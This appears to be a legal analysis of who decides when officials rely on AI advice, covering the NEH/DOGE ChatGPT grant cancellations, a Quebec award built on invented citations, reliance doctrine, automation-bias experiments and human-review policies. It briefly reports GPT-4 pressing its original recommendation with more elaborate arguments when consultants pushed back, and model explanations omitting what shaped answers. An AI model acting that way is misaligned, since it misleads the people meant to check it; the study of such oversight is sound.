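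Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings in the final lists, which marked each grant yes or no and gave a "DEI Rationale". McDonald received the lists but did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. The spreadsheet he received contained both judgements by staff who knew the field and sentences ChatGPT had generated from short descriptions.

McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project whose rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox drafted the notices and sent them from an account outside the agency, and DOGE staff typed in McDonald's signature. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of the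 Biden-era awards.

The government maintained throughout the lawsuit that McDonald had made the decisions on DOGE's advice, and McDonald testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon rejected this claim and called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf", because the emails written at the time contradicted it and because he could not explain why some grants had been kept and others had not.

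Once she had found that DOGE made the decisions, it followed easily that DOGE had exceeded its powers. Courts rarely strike down an official act as *ultra vires*, or beyond the actor's powers, when no statute provides for the challenge. A plaintiff normally has to show a plain breach of a clear statutory limit. But Congress had given DOGE no power over these grants, and a president cannot supply by executive order a power that Congress withheld. The executive orders gave it no such power either. They left decisions with the heads of agencies and told DOGE's teams to advise them. In a separate case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

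This was very different from the agency's normal practice. Earlier chairs had nearly always followed the expert council, but they could decide otherwise if they disagreed. McDonald disagreed, but the cancellations went ahead.

His disagreement also made the case easier to prove. If he had thought every cancellation was justified, he would have had no reason to write the email conceding the decision, DOGE would have had no recommendation to reject, and the government's account that the chair took advice would have been harder to disprove. The plaintiffs still needed the court's help to get the evidence. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and handed over about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

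### Whose words were ChatGPT's?

The plaintiffs also argued that the government had cancelled grants because it disliked the viewpoints they expressed, which the First Amendment forbids. The government replied that any such classification was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument and held the government responsible for the classifications, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

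The main lesson Ascher (2026) draws in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* is that language models are tools, and that agencies are wrong to treat them as sources of authority or expertise. He argues that agencies should use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work.

The court held that McDonald had not decided when he lent his name to DOGE's choices, but that DOGE had decided when it adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale. The two situations differed because Fox could have overruled ChatGPT whenever he liked, whereas McDonald could not overrule Fox. The legal issues also differed. On the question of powers, McMahon had to determine who had made the decision and whether the law allowed them to. On the First Amendment, she had to determine whether the government could disown what its employees had done with a program. Her First Amendment ruling does not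 establish that an official who has the power to decide may lawfully exercise it by copying a program's answers.

Another of the plaintiffs' claims, that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", might have tested that. US courts use this standard to set aside agency decisions that lack adequate reasoning. McMahon did not decide this claim. Recent emergency orders of the Supreme Court had made it doubtful whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs would have gained nothing more by winning it. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August.

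Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that US law contains no intrinsic barrier to automated decisions, even where software fully replaces human judgement. Under the Constitution, Congress may delegate lawmaking power only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. They reason that an automated system would easily meet this requirement, because a machine-learning algorithm works only if someone states its goal with mathematical precision.

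That argument is plausible for a program that ranks factories by their probability of breaking pollution rules. It does not fit Fox's use of ChatGPT. The developer trained the model towards a mathematically precise objective, but neither that objective nor Fox defined DEI. The constitutional doctrine also limits what Congress may give away. Whether an official may pass on a power that Congress gave her is a separate question that depends mainly on the particular statute.

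Coglianese and Lai's argument is stronger where a person still makes the final choice. They cite State v. Loomis (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing because the score was not the "determinative factor". But to apply that test, a court has to know how much the score mattered, and its main evidence is likely to be the sentencing judge's own explanation.

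### Does a decision need a mind behind it?

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter in a deputy commissioner's name. The letter said a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The office then demanded several hundred thousand dollars more in interest. It explained that an officer had entered details into a template and the computer had produced a letter that nobody intended.

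The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office in 2018, by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had concluded that the office would waive the interest, so the letter expressed no decision and did not bind the office. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority's test did not suit a time when automated systems increasingly do officials' work, and he objected that it would let an agency go back on a letter by pointing to what had or had not happened in someone's mind.

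Kerr's objection is strongest where the letter helps its recipient, who cannot know whether anybody thought about it. But the majority's test can also protect people. If an official issued a program-generated suspension without forming a view on it, the clinic could argue that the regulator had never decided to suspend. A legislature can avoid this difficulty by statute, as Australia's did for visas by providing that certain computer decisions count as the minister's own.

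In the Canadian case of Haghshenas (2023), an Iranian challenged the refusal of a work permit to start a lift business, partly because the immigration department processed applications with software called Chinook. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but held that the court had to assess whether the refusal was reasonable on the record, whether or not anyone had used such software. The judge said that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

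This approach is easy to apply, and it avoids disputes over every tool an official uses. Its weakness is that a decision that looks reasonable and has an officer's name on it will stand even if the officer always agrees with the software. The software may also have determined what the record contains, for instance by selecting which parts of an application the officer sees.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers made the lending decisions. Under the ruling, producing such a score falls under EU data protection law, which generally forbids subjecting a person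 to a decision based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious.

The Court of Justice wanted to close the gap left when the bank that made the decision could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it said it had not made the decision. The German court that referred the case had also found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

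Under the SCHUFA ruling, an adviser's influence can turn its advice into a decision, whereas in Haghshenas the officer's role settles who decided. The difference comes largely from the laws involved, because the EU rule exists to protect people from automated processing and the Canadian court was reviewing an official's decision. A high rate of agreement also counts for more under SCHUFA than it did in the humanities grants case. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score is much like a chair who nearly always follows the council, except that the council is made up of people who have considered the application.

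### An arbitrator who let a program write

In the Quebec case that Sheehan decided in April 2026, a care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. The parties had agreed to send such disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whom they chose from a list of ten. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a deadline. According to Torkin Manes, the provider's side then found that his reasons relied on articles and four court decisions that did not exist.

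A Quebec court can set aside an arbitrator's award if the arbitrator seriously breached the agreed procedure, and Sheehan set this one aside on that ground. A mistake of law would not have been enough, because the courts may not reopen the merits of an award, and the law does not list the use of AI as a ground. Parties who choose an arbitrator by name are entitled to that person's decision. An arbitrator also has to keep deliberations secret, partly so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion.

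Sheehan gave particular weight to writing reasons. He quoted an earlier appeal ruling, which said that judges often realize a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. On this view, someone who hands over the drafting gives up part of the thinking. Arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting.

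Commentators describe the result differently. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) emphasises the conclusion that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* emphasises that the invented authorities undermined the integrity of the process. The difference would matter if an arbitrator let a model write the whole award and every citation was genuine. On the delegation reading, a court should set that award aside too. In practice, the losing party would probably never find out, because in this case the false citations revealed the AI drafting.

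The ruling's point about writing applies closely to the inspector, who drafted the report with the model. The rest of the ruling does not transfer directly to a public regulator, because parties do not agree to appoint its head for a single dispute, and she has staff whose job includes drafting.

### Applying the tests to the clinic

A court could apply most of these tests to the clinic without the lost session.

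| Test | What a court would need to establish | Likely answer for the clinic | Does it need a trace of influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Who held the power and who used it | The head did both | No |
| Dictation | Whether she obeyed someone else's order | Nothing suggests an order | Yes |
| Fettering | Whether she applied a fixed rule and would not hear exceptions | Depends on the regulator's practice | No, written policy or other files could show it |
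| Morgan | Whether she considered the evidence | Yes, since she read the file | No, only proof of what she read |
| Humanities grants: who decided | Whether she could refuse | She could | No |
| Humanities grants: whose words | Whether the regulator chose the model and adopted its text | The regulator must answer for the text | No |
| Pintarich (majority) | Whether she reached a conclusion and expressed it | Yes | No |
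| Haghshenas | Whether an official decided, and reasonably on the record | She decided, and reasonableness is open | No |
| SCHUFA | Whether she drew strongly on the model's output | Unknown | Yes |
| Quebec arbitration | Whether she handed over the writing of her reasons | Unknown | Yes, at least of who drafted them |

Apart from fettering, all the tests that can be answered without tracing the advice point to the head or the regulator as the decision-maker. This makes it easy for a court to hold that the head made the decision. It gives the clinic little help if its real complaint is that she put her name to a program's opinion. To prove that, the clinic would have to show how much the model's output influenced her decision, and the evidence for that is missing.

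For SCHUFA, the head's decisions in other cases might supply some of the missing evidence. If she had suspended 200 clinics on the model's recommendation and never departed from it, a court could infer that she draws strongly on it without knowing what happened in this case. The inference would be weak if the inspector and the lawyer had agreed with the model all 200 times. Only cases in which the advisers disagreed would show whose advice she follows, and these will be rare if the inspector drafts reports with the same model. The EU rule would also protect only an individual, such as a doctor who held the licence personally, and the regulator could argue that a recommendation based on an inspector's report was not solely automated.

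The prompt could matter even where the head clearly made the decision. McMahon could find viewpoint discrimination because there was still a record of Fox's question to ChatGPT. If the inspector had typed that clinics serving a certain minority were usually badly run, the regulator would be just as responsible for the resulting text, but the clinic could not show the court that prompt.

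## How far may a decision-maker rely on advice without checking it?

The clinic's lawyer could accept that the head of the regulator made the decision and still object that she checked nothing before making it. This objection depends on what she read and asked before signing, not on whose advice she followed. She and her staff can probably describe her reading and questions even though the session with the model is lost.

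A decision-maker, such as the head of an agency, may lawfully rely on an adviser, which means acting on the adviser's facts or judgement without establishing them personally. Large organisations could not work otherwise. Courts limit this reliance, but less strictly than the owner of a closed clinic would probably expect.

### The duty of reasonable inquiry

In May 1976 the Conservatives took control of the council in Tameside, near Manchester, from Labour. Labour had arranged for the borough's secondary schools to become comprehensives that September, but the Conservatives wanted to keep some grammar schools and select pupils for them. The Education Secretary ordered the council to carry out the original plan. He could do so only if the council was acting unreasonably, and he thought it was, because too little time remained to select pupils fairly. In *Secretary of State for Education and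 Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords found no adequate basis for that view and held the order invalid.

Lord Diplock said a court should ask whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (2023) traces the duty of sufficient inquiry, as English lawyers now call it, to this sentence.

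Decision-makers have a modest duty to inquire. They judge for themselves how much inquiry is needed, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. The High Court applied that standard in 2014, when it rejected an argument by distant relatives of Richard III that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. The head of the clinic's regulator had a report from an inspector who had visited the premises. A court would probably accept that as a reasonable inquiry unless something in the file should have prompted a question.

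### What a minister is taken to know

Senior decision-makers mostly see summaries. When a summary leaves out an important fact that somebody in the department knew, a court has to decide whether the minister knew it too.

The leading Australian case concerned Ranger 68, a uranium deposit in the Northern Territory. As Wentworth (1986) recounts in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, the mining company gave vague answers about the deposit's location at an inquiry into an Aboriginal land claim. The commissioner therefore underestimated how much granting the land would harm the company. The company then wrote to the minister that the deposit lay inside the area. The minister changed twice after that. Officials gave the third minister a summary that mentioned neither the deposit nor the company's letters, and he approved the grant.

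The High Court of Australia held unanimously that the minister's decision was invalid. The statute required him to consider harm to others, and he had to use the most current information he had. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers may rely on summaries and that officials may leave out insignificant facts. Justice Brennan added that a minister who relies on a departmental summary does not delegate the decision. But if a decision is valid only when the minister has considered a particular fact, Brennan wrote, "his ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision". Both judges treated the minister as knowing what his department knew, and Wentworth thought this was now a settled general rule.

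In England, the government later tried to use the same idea as a defence. Ministers had banned kava-kava, a herbal tranquilliser, from medicines and food. An expert commission supported the ban, but one member, Professor Ernst, opposed it and had published an analysis pooling earlier studies. Officials told the minister responsible for the medicines ban about Ernst's objection and briefly gave his reasons, but did not pass on the analysis or mention his special expertise. Health-food retailers sued. The trial judge held that officials' knowledge counted as the ministers' own even if nobody had passed it on, according to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor, R (on the application of)*.

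The Court of Appeal rejected that proposition in 2005 but upheld the ban. Lord Justice Sedley held that a minister "must know or be told enough" to take account of everything the law requires, which is less than everything relevant. It was enough to know the commission's advice, that there was a dissent, and the main reasons for the dissent. The court was less comfortable that its only evidence of what the minister had been told was an official's description of the briefing. It remarked that what an honest witness makes of a document is often not what a court makes of it (*National Association of Health Stores and Another, Regina (on the Application of)*, 2005). A model's summary of an inspection report will also often differ from a court's reading of the report.

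The two cases have much in common, although lawyers sometimes present them as opposites. In Transport Action Network v Secretary of State for Transport, a 2021 challenge to the government's road-building programme, Mr Justice Holgate found that the English judges had drawn heavily on the Australian judges and had endorsed the passages by Gibbs and Brennan. Both courts would set aside a decision if the minister overlooked a significant fact that the law required him to consider. They differ over whether a department's knowledge counts as the minister's. The difference matters mainly when a government argues that somebody in the department knew, and Brennan's wording gives that argument little support even in Australia.

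Suppose the regulator's model had access to recent hygiene records that cleared the clinic but left them out of its summary for the head. Under the Australian approach, the head could not defend her decision by saying she had not seen the records, because the regulator had them. Under the English approach, she did not know about them, but her decision still fails if the law required her to consider them. Under either approach, a court would not need to find out why the model left them out.

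### When a report misleads the person who follows it

In England, elected councillors decide most contested planning applications after reading a report from a professional planning officer, and they may give few reasons of their own. If they follow the officer's recommendation, a court may assume they did so on the basis of the officer's advice, unless evidence suggests otherwise. The Court of Appeal stated this rule in Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling (2017), in which a neighbour challenged permission to replace a barn and a bungalow with four houses.

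This presumption can count against the council. The decision is unlawful if the report misled the councillors on something that mattered, nobody corrected it before the vote, and the decision "would or might have been different" without the flawed advice. Courts read these reports generously and excuse small errors. In Mansell, the officer had told councillors what the landowner could build without their permission, and the judges thought the advice impeccable. They contrasted it with earlier cases, including one in which an officer's report had misled councillors about the Victorian Society's response to a plan for retirement flats.

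A licensing head is not a planning committee, but Holgate saw a broad analogy between officers' reports and briefings to ministers. If a court extended the presumption to the clinic's case, the clinic would not have to show that the inspector's report influenced the head, because she followed its recommendation. It would still have to show that the report was seriously misleading about the danger. The regulator might reply that she would have suspended the licence anyway because the lawyer's advice and the model's output matched the report, but this reply is weak if both relied on the report for their facts.

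An accurate briefing can also tell a minister too little. In 2021 the UK government adopted a strategy for reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions. Officials had modelled the strategy's policies and told the minister that together the policies would deliver 95 percent of the cuts needed for 2033 to 2037. They had estimates for individual policies but did not show him any. In *Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth, Good Law Project v Secretary of State* (2022), the High Court (Holgate J) held that this omission made the minister's approval of the strategy unlawful.

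Nobody disputed the modelling, and courts give extra latitude to technical predictions by qualified people. Holgate also saw no need for the minister to receive detailed workings. But the minister had to judge the risk that the strategy would fail, and he could not tell from a single total whether the strategy was "overly dependent on particular policies" or whether 95 percent was too optimistic. Without the breakdown, he could not rationally decide how much weight to give the figure.

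Holgate had applied similar reasoning the year before in the High Court case *R (Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited) v Secretary of State* (2021), when he quashed consent for a road tunnel near Stonehenge. One of his two grounds was that the minister had received no summary of the expected harm to some of the individual monuments and so could not have weighed that harm.

These rulings depend on their statutes, and neither creates a general right to inspect a model. But the climate ruling is the closest guide in English law to relying on a software score that comes without reasons. A head who receives "risk: 0.87" from an advisory system does not know whether the figure reflects an infected ward or late tax returns. If the statutory test is danger to patients, she has good reason to ask what the figure reflects before giving it any weight.

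### Expert opinions that an agency may not adopt blindly

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about endangered species. A federal agency that wants to build or license something must consult a wildlife agency if the project may affect a protected species. The wildlife agency writes a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardise the species' survival. The first agency still makes the decision and must ensure that its action does not jeopardise the species' survival.

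In City of Tacoma v. FERC (2006), a dispute over a hydroelectric dam, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, said an agency must not "blindly adopt the conclusions of the consultant agency". It also held that the court should judge whether relying on the other agency's opinion was reasonable. An agency can therefore act lawfully on a mistaken opinion if it had no reason to doubt it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already set a low bar for reasonable reliance in 1990. The Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe objected to the US Navy's use of water in Nevada because of its effect on a rare fish. The Navy had relied on a wildlife agency's opinion that was based on admittedly weak information. The court accepted this because the tribe could not point to new information that the agency had failed to consider.

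Reliance is harder to defend when the defect is visible in the advice itself. The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. BLM* (2012) concerned a gas pipeline from Wyoming to Oregon. The biological opinion did not properly address the groundwater the builders would take from the habitat of protected fish, and it counted on benefits from conservation measures without treating them as part of the project. The court set aside both the opinion and the land agency's approval of the pipeline, because the approval relied on the opinion.

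Judge Berzon had reached a similar result two years earlier in a case about a fish hatchery in the Columbia River basin. The US Fish and Wildlife Service both ran the hatchery and wrote the opinion on its effects, so it was relying on its own advice. The court based its ruling on flaws in the opinion and did not object to the agency's double role.

In practice, an American agency relying on a biological opinion has to react if it receives new information or if the opinion's reasoning has a visible gap. The opinion gives reasons that a lawyer can read and attack, whereas a score gives no such reasons. A language model will give as many reasons as the user requests, but Chen and colleagues found that these may omit what influenced its answer.

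### Questioning a model and comparing advisers

A head who doubts an inspector's report can phone the inspector, who may add something the report left out, such as that the "danger" was a broken lift or that the manager became aggressive. She can also question the model and get an answer at once, but the model has not seen the clinic. Unless it can look up something new, its second answer rests on the same notes as its first.

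Questioning a model may leave people more convinced by its mistakes. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), by Randazzo and colleagues, examined how more than 70 management consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers to a business problem. When the consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or pushed back, the model often responded with more data and more elaborate arguments for its original recommendation. The study described these exchanges but did not measure how many consultants would have reached the right answer if the model had conceded, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4. Even so, the findings are a reason not to count a long conversation with a model as a check on its advice.

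Agreement between advisers creates a different difficulty. In the cases on reliance, a decision-maker's duty to look further usually arises from a sign of trouble, such as the mining company's letters, Ernst's dissent or new evidence about a rare fish. When every adviser agrees, there is no such sign, even if they all relied on the same source.

None of these cases imposed a duty to ask whether advisers who agreed had reached their views independently. A lawyer could argue for such a duty from Tameside and the climate ruling. The minister needed the breakdown of the 95 percent because he had to know whether the total depended too much on a few policies. Similarly, the head cannot know how much weight to give three matching recommendations without knowing how many separate judgements they reflect. A court might resist this argument if it obliged every official to investigate every adviser.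 The argument would be stronger where the decision-maker knew that staff drafted with the same model that advised her.

### Do people check?

The law assumes that a person who receives advice can assess it. Experiments have tested that assumption, and the older ones on public decisions do not show that people simply trust machines too much.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that conflicted with it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the experiments. In the second, they were more inclined to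 follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants in the third did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that the civil servants had been made wary by a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

This is good evidence that people do not generally prefer machine advice. It does not show that they check advice enough, because someone who defers equally to an expert and an algorithm may be checking neither.

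Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people's reliance on AI advice varied with their experience of AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated security task, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the study provides little direct evidence of how far trained officers trust targeting software.

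Language models may change how people rely on advice, because they produce fluent explanations and people use them to reason as well as to predict. Experiments with these models have tested doctors and consultants more often than officials.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The gap somewhat overstates the harm, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. Still, trained professionals missed many of the planted errors in their own field.

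An earlier experiment with 758 consultants did include people who worked without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on a task chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84 percent of the unaided consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who had GPT-4. Among those who had GPT-4, the consultants who were briefly trained to use it did worse than those who were not, perhaps because the training made them more confident in the model.

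Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the benefit of good advice separately from the harm of bad advice. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that they could consult or ignore. The researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the unaided level when the assistant was right and fell 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback did not remove the pattern. Solving puzzles is very different from reviewing a licensing file, but everyone in these experiments had the information needed to find the error.

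Better models make fewer mistakes, which helps overall but may make each remaining mistake harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An official checking a system that has been right for months is likewise looking for something rare.

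Few experiments have varied whether another adviser agrees with the system. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) came close by giving participants an AI recommendation together with a second opinion from either another person or another AI model. Participants who always saw both relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right, whether the second opinion came from a person or a model. When participants could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting correct ones more often.

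Those second opinions were useful partly because they could conflict with the AI. The experiment does not reproduce the situation in the clinic, where the second and third advisers may have repeated the first adviser's advice. To test this directly, researchers could show professionals the same wrong recommendation, add a colleague who agrees with it, and tell only some of them that the colleague had used the same model. Until someone runs this test on officials, it is plausible but unproven that they check less when a colleague agrees.

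### Does it help to require a human reviewer?

Many governments have responded to automated advice by requiring a person to review it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited decisions without human involvement, some required that officials keep discretion to override the software, and some required that the involvement be "meaningful". Under European data protection guidance, which belongs to the last group, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

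Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They fail to spot an algorithm's errors, and their overrides are often wrong. Explaining the output does not reliably help and can increase trust in bad advice. He also argues that the policies let an agency adopt a flawed tool it could not justify using without human review, because it can point to the reviewer as the safeguard. The requirement makes the tool seem acceptable without improving it, and shifts attention from the people who chose the tool to the person who signs the decision.

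Poland's former system for sorting unemployed people fits his description. Software assigned each person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they were offered. Clerks could change the profile, but according to official figures they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. As with the humanities chairs, frequent agreement alone does not prove that nobody checked. But the clerks had only a score to rely on, with no peer review, and they had little time and a queue of people waiting.

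A reviewer can also make results worse by overruling correct recommendations. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 3 of the 10 but overrules 5 percent of the 90 correct ones, which adds 4.5 errors on average. The agency ends up with 11.5 errors instead of 10. At that rate of wrongful overruling, the reviewer has to catch 45 percent of the system's mistakes to break even. Few agencies know how often their own reviewers catch mistakes or overrule correct recommendations.

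Defenders of human review reply that most failures come from badly designed review, and there is evidence for this. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that forced people to think first, for instance by making them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chooses software by staff preference may end up with a less effective design.

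A well-designed procedure can also improve how people work with language models. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases. In the collaborative groups, the clinician and the model each gave a separate assessment, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. These clinicians scored 85 or 82 percent, depending on whether the model or the clinician went first, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75 percent. The model alone scored 90 percent, so the study shows that the procedure helped clinicians use good advice, but it provides much less evidence about whether the procedure would protect them from bad advice.

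Training has worked less well. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of it and still followed planted errors, and warnings did not protect participants in the writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Practice finding a particular system's mistakes might work better than general lessons about AI, but an agency would have to test that on its own staff.

Green and his critics disagree less than it first appears, because he does not want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the tool is suitable and that its planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this evidence. An agency with well-designed human review could meet that requirement. His criticism remains convincing against the far more common rule that only requires a person at the end of the process, especially where that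 person has no information beyond the system's output.

### What a genuine review of the clinic file would have required

The head of the regulator probably met the legal minimum by reading the file. To have a chance of finding the mistake, she would have had to start with what the inspector had recorded at the clinic, such as photographs, temperature logs or the names of missing medicines. She also needed to form a provisional view of the danger before reading three documents that all recommended suspension.

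She then needed to ask the inspector what could have hurt a patient, and how soon. An honest inspector could say whether there had been an unlocked drug cupboard or only untidy paperwork, even without remembering who wrote which sentence. If nothing the inspector saw supported the word "danger", the head would have found the error without tracing where it came from.

The decision-maker could have asked how the inspector had drafted the report, which would have taken a minute and shown her that two of her three advisers were connected. She could have asked the lawyer whether he had tested the facts or had only advised that the regulator may suspend a clinic if the facts are as stated. If he had not tested them, his legal advice was useful but was not evidence about the clinic. She also needed to find out what staff had given the model, because if they had given it the inspector's report, its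 agreement was almost worthless as confirmation.

The review should also have covered the clinic's own account and the harm that closure would do to patients who depended on it. A court might call that harm "obviously material", the term in English law for a fact so important that ignoring it would be irrational even if the statute does not list it. Considering it would have led her to alternatives, such as conditions on the licence or closing one treatment room.

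A decision-maker may check less when the decision is urgent. If the report had described patients receiving contaminated injections that morning, she would have been right to suspend the clinic before asking questions, provided the law allowed a short suspension and she asked them afterwards. With a few days available, she could have sent a second inspector who had read neither the report nor the model's output. That would have taken a day's work and given her a second judgement about the clinic itself.

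## What do courts do when the record does not show what shaped a decision?

Suppose the head of the regulator asked her advisers none of those questions, and the clinic challenges the suspension in court. Judicial review relies mainly on documents, so the judge will not visit the clinic. But nothing in the regulator's file shows which recommendation persuaded the head of the regulator.

Courts have some ways to find out more, which vary by country. When those fail, the result depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses when a fact cannot be established.

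### What an American court sees

An American court reviews an agency's decision on the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had before it when it decided. Under the presumption of regularity, the court also assumes that officials did their work properly unless someone produces evidence that they did not.

The record often leaves out the advice. In Oceana v. Ross (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that documents from an agency's internal deliberations before a decision do not normally belong in the record. Staff recommendations and drafts often count as deliberative documents. An agency could argue that a model's recommendation does too, and the clinic might then never see it.

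The clinic's lawyer cannot ordinarily question the official either. That rule comes from United States v. Morgan, decided in 1941 when the Kansas City livestock dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the disputed rates again, on a record of 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. The trial court let the market agents question him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. They emphasised that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his own officials urged points in their favour. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". No litigant may question a judge in that way, and the Court thought agencies deserved the same respect.

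The agents had been asking about an adviser's influence, and the Court barred such questions. The ruling keeps some evidence from courts, but people report poorly on what influenced them, so courts may lose less good evidence than it seems.

Thirty years later the Court made exceptions. The Secretary of Transportation had approved an interstate highway through a public park in Memphis, although Congress had forbidden this unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He made no formal findings, and the lower courts upheld his approval on affidavits written for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected those affidavits as an inadequate basis for review and sent the case back for a judge to examine the full record. Because the Secretary had made no formal findings at the time, the judge could also require the officials to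 testify. If an agency did make findings at the time, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials can be required to testify. After a trial lasting several weeks, the judge found that the Secretary had not properly made the determination the statute required, and the highway was never built through the park.

Under these rules, an agency that writes down its reasons when it makes a decision is better protected from questioning. That made sense when writing reasons took some thought. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to have a language model draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts, for a human referee to check and sign. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Every ruling would come with reasons written at the time of the decision, whether or not the referee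 had thought about them.

American courts also hold an agency to the reasons it gave. In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them share in the new company on equal terms with other holders of that stock, relying on court rulings about managers' duties that it took to be settled. Those rulings did not support the refusal. In court, the Commission defended its order with a new argument based on its experience of reorganisations. The U.S. Supreme Court would not consider whether this argument was good, because the Commission had not acted on it. The Commission then reached the same result for the new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* contrasts the rule for agencies with the treatment of Congress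 and the lower courts, whose acts and judgments can be upheld on grounds they never stated.

For the clinic, Chenery would stop the regulator's lawyers from arguing that the lawyer's advice alone justified the suspension, because the head gave the inspector's findings as her reason. The court still would not know whether those findings had actually persuaded her. Courts sometimes look behind a stated reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation, that the question would help enforce voting rights, was contrived. But the challengers in that case had internal emails and testimony to prove it.

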